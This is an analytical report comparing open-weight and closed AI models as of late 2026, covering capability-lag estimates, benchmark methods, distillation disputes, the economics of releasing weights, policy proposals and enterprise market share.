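*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures both the capability gap and the time lag as of 3 December 2026, using the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 31 points lower, at 337. Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days (about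 six months) behind.

A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and had reached 93 days by 3 December. Amazon had released Ergo just two days before then, so its lag had grown only from 175 days to 177. Figures quoted at release are therefore lower than the lag a customer faces on an average day.

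The estimated lag also depends slightly on whether an open-weight model is dated from its launch or from the release of its weights. Moonshot launched the earlier Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Using the later date would add 11 days to the lag.

All of these figures give the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model can match, but nobody knows yet how long open-weight developers will need to match Fable 5.2.

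### How an index combines benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because it stops separating the best models once they all get nearly everything right. An index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks on one scale, even if some models have scores on only some of them.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has a capability θ, task *j* has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

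$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Because the fit accounts for each task's difficulty, CAISI can compare models that have attempted different tasks.

CAISI scales the results so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. In its May 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5 (3 to the power of 2.3). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

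Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) works on a similar principle but combines the overall scores from each benchmark. Its scale sets GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in mid-2024, at 130. Points have no meaning in themselves, but they can be converted roughly into time. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, one point represents a little less than a month of progress.

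In October 2025 Epoch AI used the index to estimate that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months). For each score that both groups had reached, it measured how long open-weight models took to match closed ones. The average capability gap was 7 points (90% confidence interval 0 to 14). Both gaps varied widely over the period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024 and stayed level with the frontier until OpenAI released o1-mini seven weeks later.

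In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four months and 8 index points behind the best closed models, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. This test was generous to open-weight models. Epoch AI re-estimated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those runs.

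Epoch AI's estimate of the lag would rise from four months to six if the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright. The gap in points is also more consistent with the longer figure, since 8 points at 14 points a year is almost seven months. Raschka counts from the day a closed model first matched or passed the open-weight score, which is closer to the stricter rule. His three-month estimate is therefore better compared with Epoch AI's six months than with its four, although the two indices use different tests.

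The rise from three months to four is weak evidence of a growing lag. Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates, and four months is well within the earlier estimate's interval.

### Public and private tests

Developers may train a model on tasks very similar to those in a public benchmark, or the benchmark's questions may end up in the training data by accident. Both are much less likely with a private benchmark, whose tasks the tester keeps secret.

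CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the measured gap can depend on the choice of benchmarks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, some of them private, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it didn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

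CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the gap on individual tests. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026. The table compares its percentage scores with those of GPT-5.5, which was two months older.

| Benchmark | Task | Access | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | Public | 98.6 | 100.0 |
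| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Public | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | Public | 75.3 | 81.0 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Cybersecurity puzzles | Public | 39.3 | 70.5 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on a browser component | Public | 21.4 | 40.7 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | Private | 41.7 | 78.0 |

SWE-bench Verified and PortBench both test software engineering, but the two models differ by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and by 36 on PortBench, which is private. We would expect this pattern if developers had tuned their models to the public test.

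Tuning can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two cyber benchmarks are public and still show GPT-5.5 far ahead. Both models score close to 100% on the mathematics test, so it couldn't reveal a large difference in ability. Private benchmarks often seem to show a longer lag partly because they are newer and harder.

A broader 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found the same pattern. For each score threshold that an open-weight model passed, it measured how many months earlier a closed model had first done so. The thresholds were usually five percentage points apart. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. Some of the difference may come from how testers run the models. To keep private questions away from the developers, testers often use an outside hosting company, and a faulty installation there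 can make an open-weight model look worse than it is. A faulty installation doesn't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled and checked the installation by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

High scores also don't always mean that people prefer using a model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, report that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests they selected, but that their firm still prefers Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to the difference between benchmarks and real work. One firm's preference is weak evidence, but it agrees with the private test results. Epoch AI likewise thinks its four-month estimate probably understates the lag, because open-weight models tend to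 do worse on private benchmarks.

### The lag differs by task

On some tasks, open-weight models have not lagged. When it launched in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which means coding the parts of a website or program that users see. Arena ranks models by votes from people who compare their output without knowing which model produced it. Axios notes that American officials and AI companies had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind.

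The same model, K3, was much further behind on cyberattacks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American government testing bodies, tested K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. On ExploitBench, K3 never took full control of the target program, while the best models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average.

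Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) places other tasks between these extremes. K3 scored 88.3 and Sol 88.8 on a test of command-line work. Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work, which means judges should prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. The gap was larger when models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, and many of the scores it quotes come from the models' own developers, so the results that favour closed models are more persuasive.

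The gap seems to depend on a task's length as well as its subject. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short cyber tasks. In a long network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the larger gap as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. It also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the skill for a particular step or because they couldn't keep a long plan going.

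Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and found that both have strong capabilities for building complete cyberattacks. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about five months before and offered it only to selected users. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in drawing attention to the risks of Z.ai's models.

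Open-weight models also lag on tasks unrelated to cyber skills. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes a test in which models reason about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on it in September 2026, although the best scores had jumped from 28% to 80% in ten months. A general index averages over tasks like these, so its result depends partly on how many of each kind it includes.

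### Models that labs keep to themselves

These estimates usually date a closed model from its announcement or release, but labs often have a model for months before that. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate a delay of 114 days for Fable if its training ended in mid-February 2026. Counting from the end of training would add roughly four to seven months to the lag behind those two models, minus the time open-weight developers took to release their own models after training.

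The release date is the fairer measure for competition between products, since customers can't buy a model that a lab keeps to itself. The earlier date, when the lab first has the model, matters more for developing the next one, because a lab can use an unreleased model to help build its successor. Raschka and Epoch AI both warn that private models may make the real gap larger than their figures, though nobody outside the labs can say by how much.

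### Why the same lag can mean a growing gap

A lag in months doesn't show how much more a customer can do with the leading model. The 50% time horizon makes this easier to see. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

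Time horizons have grown exponentially. Suppose that the best closed model's horizon doubles every *d* months and that open-weight models follow the same path *L* months later. The closed model has then had *L* more months of growth, which is *L*/*d* doublings, so

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{closed horizon}}{\text{open-weight horizon}} = 2^{L/d}$$

Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found a lag of about 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. At that rate, closed models can handle tasks 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time, from November 2026, is 3.6 months. In January it had estimated an even shorter doubling time since 2024 of 89 days, down from 109 before METR (2026) revised its set of tasks. The table keeps the lag at 4.4 months and assumes that the best closed model has a time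 horizon of 24 hours.

| Doubling time | Ratio | Open-weight horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.74 | 13.8 hours |
| 3.6 months | 2.33 | 10.3 hours |
| 89 days (2.9 months) | 2.84 | 8.5 hours |

If progress speeds up, the gap between open and closed models can grow while the lag stays constant. Even if the ratio of their horizons stays the same, the difference in hours grows as the horizons get longer. At a ratio of 1.74, a closed model with a 12-hour horizon is about 5 hours ahead, and one with a 24-hour horizon is about 10 hours ahead.

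Mozilla's own trends suggest that open-weight models are catching up, because their time horizon doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would close the 1.74-fold gap in about 11 months. But if the horizon of closed models doubles every 3.6 months instead, the gap is slowly widening. The two rates for closed models come from different periods and sets of tasks, so the data don't establish whether the gap is narrowing or widening. Mozilla also calls its calculation a simplified reproduction.

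Mozilla also concludes that either kind of model can do a task of under eight hours and neither can do one of over twelve. These cutoffs are too sharp, because a 50% horizon is the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time, and success becomes gradually less likely as tasks get longer. A customer who needs a model to succeed 80% of the time has to limit it to much shorter tasks. METR estimates this 80% horizon too, but cautions that its curve has too few parameters to fit it separately from the 50% horizon (METR, 2026).

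The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a similar acceleration. Its best score was about 159 in April 2026. By November, the best score was 174, held by Fable 5.2, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That is 15 points in less than seven months, about twice the earlier rate of 14 points a year, although scores can move by a few points when Epoch AI re-estimates the index. Fable 5.1 had 166 points in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Fable 5.1 on this index, as it does on the one Raschka used, it is 8 points behind the leader. In the spring, an 8-point gap corresponded to a lag of four to six months. At the current pace, it would correspond to about three and a half months.

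### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues object to judging models of all periods by one set of benchmarks. A benchmark from 2023 could distinguish between that year's models, but it is of little use for judging a model that works as an agent for hours. They therefore divide the history of models into three eras, each with its own tests, and measure how long open-weight models took to catch up with the first important closed model of each era.

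Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones halves with each era of AI development. In the early scaling era, Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 17 months after OpenAI opened that model to developers. In the reasoning era, an updated DeepSeek R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

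They are right that old tests can hide a new lead. But three eras make a short trend, and the last figure is close to half only if Opus 4.5 is the model to catch. Their method also measures how fast others match the first model of an era, while the leaders keep improving. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.7 when Kimi K2.6 caught up with Opus 4.5. The results also depend heavily on the choice of tests. On the index Raschka used, the original R1 was 130 days behind when it was released in January 2025, exactly the time since o1-preview's release. On Cloutier and colleagues' tests, it was still 12 points short, and DeepSeek needed another four months to close the gap.

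In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, drew a straight line through the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on that date. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, didn't take this forecast too seriously. He repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. The flat trend turned out to be the better guide, since the lag on 3 December was the 93 days that Raschka measured on a related index.

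Raschka's figures for earlier releases don't show a steady decline in the lag either. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. K3.1 Pro has the shortest lag of the four, but Llama's, more than two years earlier, was only seven days longer. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the lag had been growing since R1 came out, on both public and private tests. It predates Kimi K3, so it can't show whether the summer and autumn releases reversed this.

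For general capability, the lag has been roughly steady for more than two years, at about three to six months on public tests and probably longer on private ones. It shrinks when a strong open-weight model comes out and grows again when a closed lab moves ahead. In front-end coding, it had disappeared by July 2026. In cyber skills, AISI found that it shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026. Epoch AI's October figure of 6–7 months comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown again, but it gives no sign of further shrinking. The case for a growing gap is strongest for long tasks that a model has to finish alone. The length of the tasks models can complete keeps doubling, so a steady lag of about four months leaves open-weight models further behind in hours of work each time.

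## Why do open-weight models keep up, and what could stop them?

Open-weight developers have kept their lag behind the frontier roughly steady on far smaller budgets than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because matching a result costs less than reaching it first. But someone has to fund models that anyone can download for free, and that funding looks less secure than the technical advantages of following other developers.

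### Why following is cheaper than leading

The compute needed for a given result falls as researchers find better training methods. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had halved about every eight months for language models, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 3.3 halvings to match the leader's result, which would take about 27 months at the central rate and 17 to 47 months across the interval. Most estimates put open-weight models no more than ten months behind, so this trend can explain only part of the catch-up. Compute requirements may fall faster just after a new technique appears, as they did when R1 matched o1 with roughly a tenth of the computation.

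Published research also lets labs that are behind skip experiments that someone else has paid for. Such experiments take up most of a leading lab's research compute. OpenAI kept its method for training o1 secret, but other labs could see from o1 that teaching a model to reason at length was worth the effort. DeepSeek worked out its own method and published it in January 2025. It trained its R1 model largely by having it attempt mathematics and coding problems and rewarding each correct answer. Other labs could then start from that method.

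Open developers build on each other's models as well as their papers. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3, and Z.ai's GLM-5 uses a DeepSeek technique that reduces the computation needed to process long texts. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026 version) cites an August count of more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Many adaptations only make a model easier to run, for example by storing each parameter less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. These adaptations help a model spread but don't bring it closer to the frontier. The leading labs can also read everything that open developers publish, so shared research narrows the gap only if open developers gain more from it than the leading labs do.

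Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. For example, Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines, which now offers an open-weight model called Inkling. Yang Zhilin worked in Google's and Meta's AI research groups before he founded Moonshot. Nobody has measured how many months such moves save open developers in catching up. Open developers lose people too. *What comes next with open models*, an essay in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, mentions that key staff left Qwen.

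### What distillation transfers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many prompts, keeps the good answers and trains the student to reproduce them token by token. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer *y*, training reduces the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *p* is the probability that the student assigns to the next token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. The loss is low when the student would probably have written the same answer itself. A model that learns by trial and error has to find a good solution before it can learn from it, while a distilled model gets worked solutions from the start.

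In 2025, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. When trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with DeepSeek's much larger R1 model, it scored 72.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, close to R1's own 79.8%. The same Qwen model scored 47.0% when trained by trial and error instead. However, DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning to train on, and closed labs usually hide or summarise their models' reasoning.

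Labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but the dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it was accusing seven Chinese labs, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, and alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on the replies.

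If these counts are right, the labs in the February case collected about 20 times as much material as DeepSeek used in its experiment, and Alibaba collected about 190 times as much. But a count of exchanges doesn't show how much Claude's answers improved the models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without those answers, and no lab has published such a comparison for a leading open-weight model.

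Opinions differ widely on how much distilling American models has helped Chinese developers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report with the House select committee on China, concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees cite federal investigations that found proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, which is evidence that extraction took place but not of how much it contributed. Lambert thinks distillation helps quality only "a bit" and expects it to become harder as models turn into agents. A chatbot's answers can be used directly as training data, but an agent learns in a complex practice environment, which a lab can easily keep private.

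Better evidence may come soon. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026), published in October, gives early estimates that new defences have cut the data harvested from Claude by 90 to 99%. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) explains that one of these defences stops users from editing the earlier part of a conversation, a way of drawing out the model's reasoning. If distillation is the main reason open-weight models keep up, they should fall further behind as labs release models trained after the change. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, too soon to show whether this is happening. The test will also be imperfect, because labs can distil other companies' models or reuse data they already have.

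### A model of how open to be

A company that gives away its weights needs another way to recover the cost of training. Xu and colleagues built a formal two-period model of the choice to give weights away. An incumbent developer sells access to its AI model, and a deployer, such as the coding company Cursor, adapts it for its own users. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing model at a low fee, and the deployer chooses between the two.

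The incumbent starts by setting a fee, either high or low, and a level of openness *η*. Openness covers everything that makes a model easier to adapt, including weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. The deployer then decides how much effort *Q* to put into adapting the model, at a cost of

$$C = \frac{cQ^2}{1 + \eta}$$

where *c* sets the general level of costs. Greater openness makes adaptation cheaper, so the deployer does more of it, attracts more use and pays the incumbent more in fees.

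In the second period, that openness also helps the entrant, because the deployer can reuse public tools and settings with the entrant's model. This divides the cost of adapting the entrant's model by 1 + *η*₁, where *η*₁ is the incumbent's openness in the first period. But the deployer has also learned how the incumbent's model behaves, which divides the cost of staying by 1 + *kQ*₁. Here *Q*₁ is the effort it made in the first period and *k* is how much that experience helps. Both developers charge the same low fee in the second period and are equally open, so the deployer stays if

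$$kQ_1 \geq \eta_1$$

The table applies the paper's equations to one of its numerical examples, in which the deployer earns 5 per unit of use, *c* is 1, the fee is 2.5 or 0.5, and openness can be at most 1.5.

| Value of experience (*k*) | Best strategy | First fee | First openness | Deployer's second model | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | Entrant's | 7.8 |
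| 0.21 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.36 | Incumbent's | 8.1 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | Incumbent's | 9.0 |

The paper's main result is that the most profitable level of openness for the incumbent can fall and then rise as experience becomes more valuable. When experience is worth little, keeping the deployer would cost the incumbent too much, so it opens the model fully, charges a high fee and lets the deployer leave. When experience is worth more, the incumbent restricts openness to make leaving harder. When it is worth more still, the incumbent charges a low fee and makes the model more open again, because the deployer builds up so much experience that it stays anyway.

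A rule that forces developers to be fully open can therefore backfire. In the last row of the table, the incumbent could no longer keep the deployer, so it would raise its first fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The deployer's effort would fall from 5.1 to 3.1 in the first period, although cheaper adaptation would raise it in the second. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap if it lowers welfare overall. In this example, the trap needs a *k* above about 0.257, and the analysis covers values only up to 0.267, so the range in which a mandate does harm may be narrow.

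The economic model simplifies two things that matter for concentration. It treats competing AI models as equally capable and omits the cost of training them, so it explains how open a developer should be but not who can afford to develop an AI model. It also assumes that the incumbent sets the price of running its AI model. In practice, any hosting company can usually run downloaded weights without paying the developer.

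### Who pays for free models?

Alibaba fits the theory best, and Xu and colleagues use it as their reference case. It gives away Qwen models and charges for running them on its cloud, so it can earn money from companies that have learned to work with Qwen. But Alderson reports in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that Alibaba has also begun to release some models first or only through its API. That looks like a move towards the Defend strategy, though Alibaba may simply need the revenue.

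Moonshot has no large cloud business, but it sells API access and coding subscriptions. Lambert notes strong demand for Moonshot's and Z.ai's coding subscriptions, since most people would rather pay for a cheap service than run a huge model themselves. Releasing free weights also brings a small company attention that it would otherwise need a sales force and advertising to get.

DeepSeek fits less well, because its owner High-Flyer covered its early costs and it has made its licences more permissive. The House committees give another explanation for Chinese developers in general, saying that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help them sustain heavy losses. They also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a plan to combine cheap exports with lasting dependence on Chinese technology. In the formal model's terms, this is the Dominate strategy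 with a government covering part of the costs.

Nvidia has the clearest commercial motive to fund open-weight models, since companies that run them need chips. The venture investor Tunguz reports that Nvidia has committed $26 billion over five years to open-weight models and infrastructure. Tunguz sees this as protection against the large cloud companies that buy its chips. The commitment averages $5.2 billion a year, about a fifth of the earlier rough estimate of Anthropic's annual spending on research compute. That is enough to pay for a serious development programme, but not to match the leaders' budgets.

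Meta has twice changed its policy on releasing model weights. It published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own applications and an API. In October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept the stronger Muse Wonder closed. The usual explanation for Llama was that free models weaken competitors who charge for theirs, while Meta earns its money from advertising. Lambert doubts this can justify spending billions on each generation. Meta's new approach costs it less, because it gives away a model only once it has a better one to sell. If other companies copy it, open-weight models will keep improving but will stay behind the frontier, because companies will keep their best models closed.

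### The supply depends on a few companies

Hugging Face is the main website for sharing open-weight models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from the site between June 2020 and August 2025. It counted one download per user per day. Most of its comparisons include only models less than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses.

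Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40 to 60% of open-weight model downloads before late 2022. Their share then fell sharply as volunteers and small groups adapted image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Downloads became more concentrated again in 2025, this time among Chinese companies. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%. DeepSeek and Qwen alone had 14%.

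These shares are still low compared with those in the closed market. The squared shares of the ten largest uploaders add up to about 460, and all the others could add only about 100, so the HHI is far below the 1,800 threshold. However, these figures understate the original developers' importance, because the largest uploader, with 16.4%, is a group that repackages other developers' models. The data also include small models and image generators, which don't compete with Fable or Astra.

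The supply of open-weight models is much more concentrated among those close to the frontier. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, September 2026) noted that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese and named four, made by Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. American companies have since released Muse Spark Open and Amazon's Ergo. By Raschka's figures for 3 December, open-weight competition would have survived the removal of every Chinese model, but its lag behind the frontier would have increased from 93 days to 177.

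### What could end the supply?

China's shortage of compute is the most direct limit on its developers. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. Comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between the countries, and Chinese labs can rent compute abroad. Still, the shortage leaves labs with less compute for experiments and for serving customers. It may also encourage them to publish their weights, since companies elsewhere can then run the models on their own chips.

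Lambert expects the gap to grow for this reason, and because the leaders are moving into fields such as law and healthcare, where the useful training data isn't on the public web. He also expects funding problems to leave fewer open developers. In an essay from early 2026, he estimated the gap at 6 to 18 months, longer than most later estimates. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro have since kept the lag on general tests at about three months, so the wider gap he predicted has not yet appeared on those tests.

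Developers are also attaching commercial conditions to their weights. Alderson reports that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 goes further. According to Tunguz, it requires hosting companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a Z.ai security review before they can sell access to the model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all exceed that threshold. The display rule is a small burden for customers, but the review gives Z.ai some control over who hosts its model, which weakens the price competition that open weights make possible. Z.ai still released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under a licence without these conditions.

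Alderson worries that most of the best open-weight developers could stop publishing weights altogether, and that China might merge its labs into one or two national companies. So far, developers have withheld some flagship models and added conditions to others, but Moonshot, Z.ai, Meta and Amazon have all published weights since August.

American restrictions are mostly still proposals. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the results of an inquiry that began in April with letters to companies including Anysphere, the developer of Cursor. The two Republican chairmen who led the inquiry compare Chinese AI models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal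 contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and requiring a list of the AI components in a product. The chairmen also want an American open-weight programme. They asked the administration to give the programme's developers access to federal computing resources and to have government agencies use their models, according to the Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

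None of these recommendations is law. The same Reuters story reports that the administration was considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which would discourage use without banning it. A bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation. Z.ai was already on the list, which restricts exports to foreign companies, for other reasons, and it still released GLM-5.3.

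The effect on concentration would depend on which proposals the government adopted. A ban on Chinese models in federal work would remove the strongest open-weight competitors from that market, while free compute for American developers would help to replace them. In July, 32 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, urged the government not to restrict open weights prematurely. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports their argument that open weights keep the economic benefits of AI from ending up in a few hands. Several signatories sell chips or hosting for open-weight models, so they have a commercial interest in keeping them unrestricted.

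Beijing could cut off the supply of open-weight models more quickly than Washington because most of the leading developers are in China. The House committees refer to reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, but don't describe a decision to do so. Such a limit would conflict with the State Council's instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence.

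No government or developer can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so today's open-weight models would stay in use even if new releases ended. But those models would not improve, so they would fall further behind closed ones. If the time horizons of closed models kept doubling every 3.6 months, the leading closed models would be able to handle tasks ten times as long after a year.

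## Do open-weight models take the leaders' revenue or cap their prices?

Open-weight models do a growing share of the work that businesses give to AI, but they bring in only a small share of the revenue. They also limit what the leading labs can charge, more so for simple work than for work where mistakes are expensive.

### More tokens, less money

Menlo Ventures estimates that open-weight models handled 19% of American enterprises' tokens in September 2026, up from 11% a year earlier. Over the same year their share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4%, according to 岳, who also gives the prices behind the split. Businesses paid an average of $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and about $0.70 for closed ones. Together these figures reproduce the 4%:

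$$\frac{0.19 \times 0.13}{0.19 \times 0.13 + 0.81 \times 0.70} \approx 0.042$$

At those prices, open-weight models would need about 84% of all tokens to earn half the money.

The spending share fell because open-weight prices dropped to about a third of their 2025 level. If the price had stayed at roughly $0.39, the same 19% of tokens would have accounted for nearly 12% of spending, although some of that use would not have happened at the higher price. The 2025 shares imply an average closed price of around $0.75 that year. This figure is rough because the inputs are rounded, but closed models appear to have become only slightly cheaper on average, while open-weight prices fell by about two-thirds.

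Spending on open-weight models may have grown even as their share of the market fell. If spending on all models grew 5.4-fold, as total enterprise spending on using AI did, then spending on open-weight models grew about 3.6-fold.

The 19% is also a return to an earlier level. Enterprise use of open-weight models had fallen from 19% to 11% in the previous year, according to a summary of Menlo's 2025 report on stateofai.pages.dev. But most of the spending on them now goes to Chinese models. Chinese open-weight models had 1% of enterprise API use in 2025. In 2026 they took 89% of open-weight spending, with Moonshot's Kimi at 61%, DeepSeek at 15%, Z.ai's GLM at 11% and Alibaba's Qwen at 3%. Meta's Llama had 7%.

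Open-weight spending is about as concentrated as the whole API market. The squares of those five shares add up to 4,125, compared with 4,067 for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the API market. If open-weight models took half of all API spending and the shares within each group stayed the same, the index would fall to about 2,160, still above the 1,800 threshold.

### Why other sources show much higher shares

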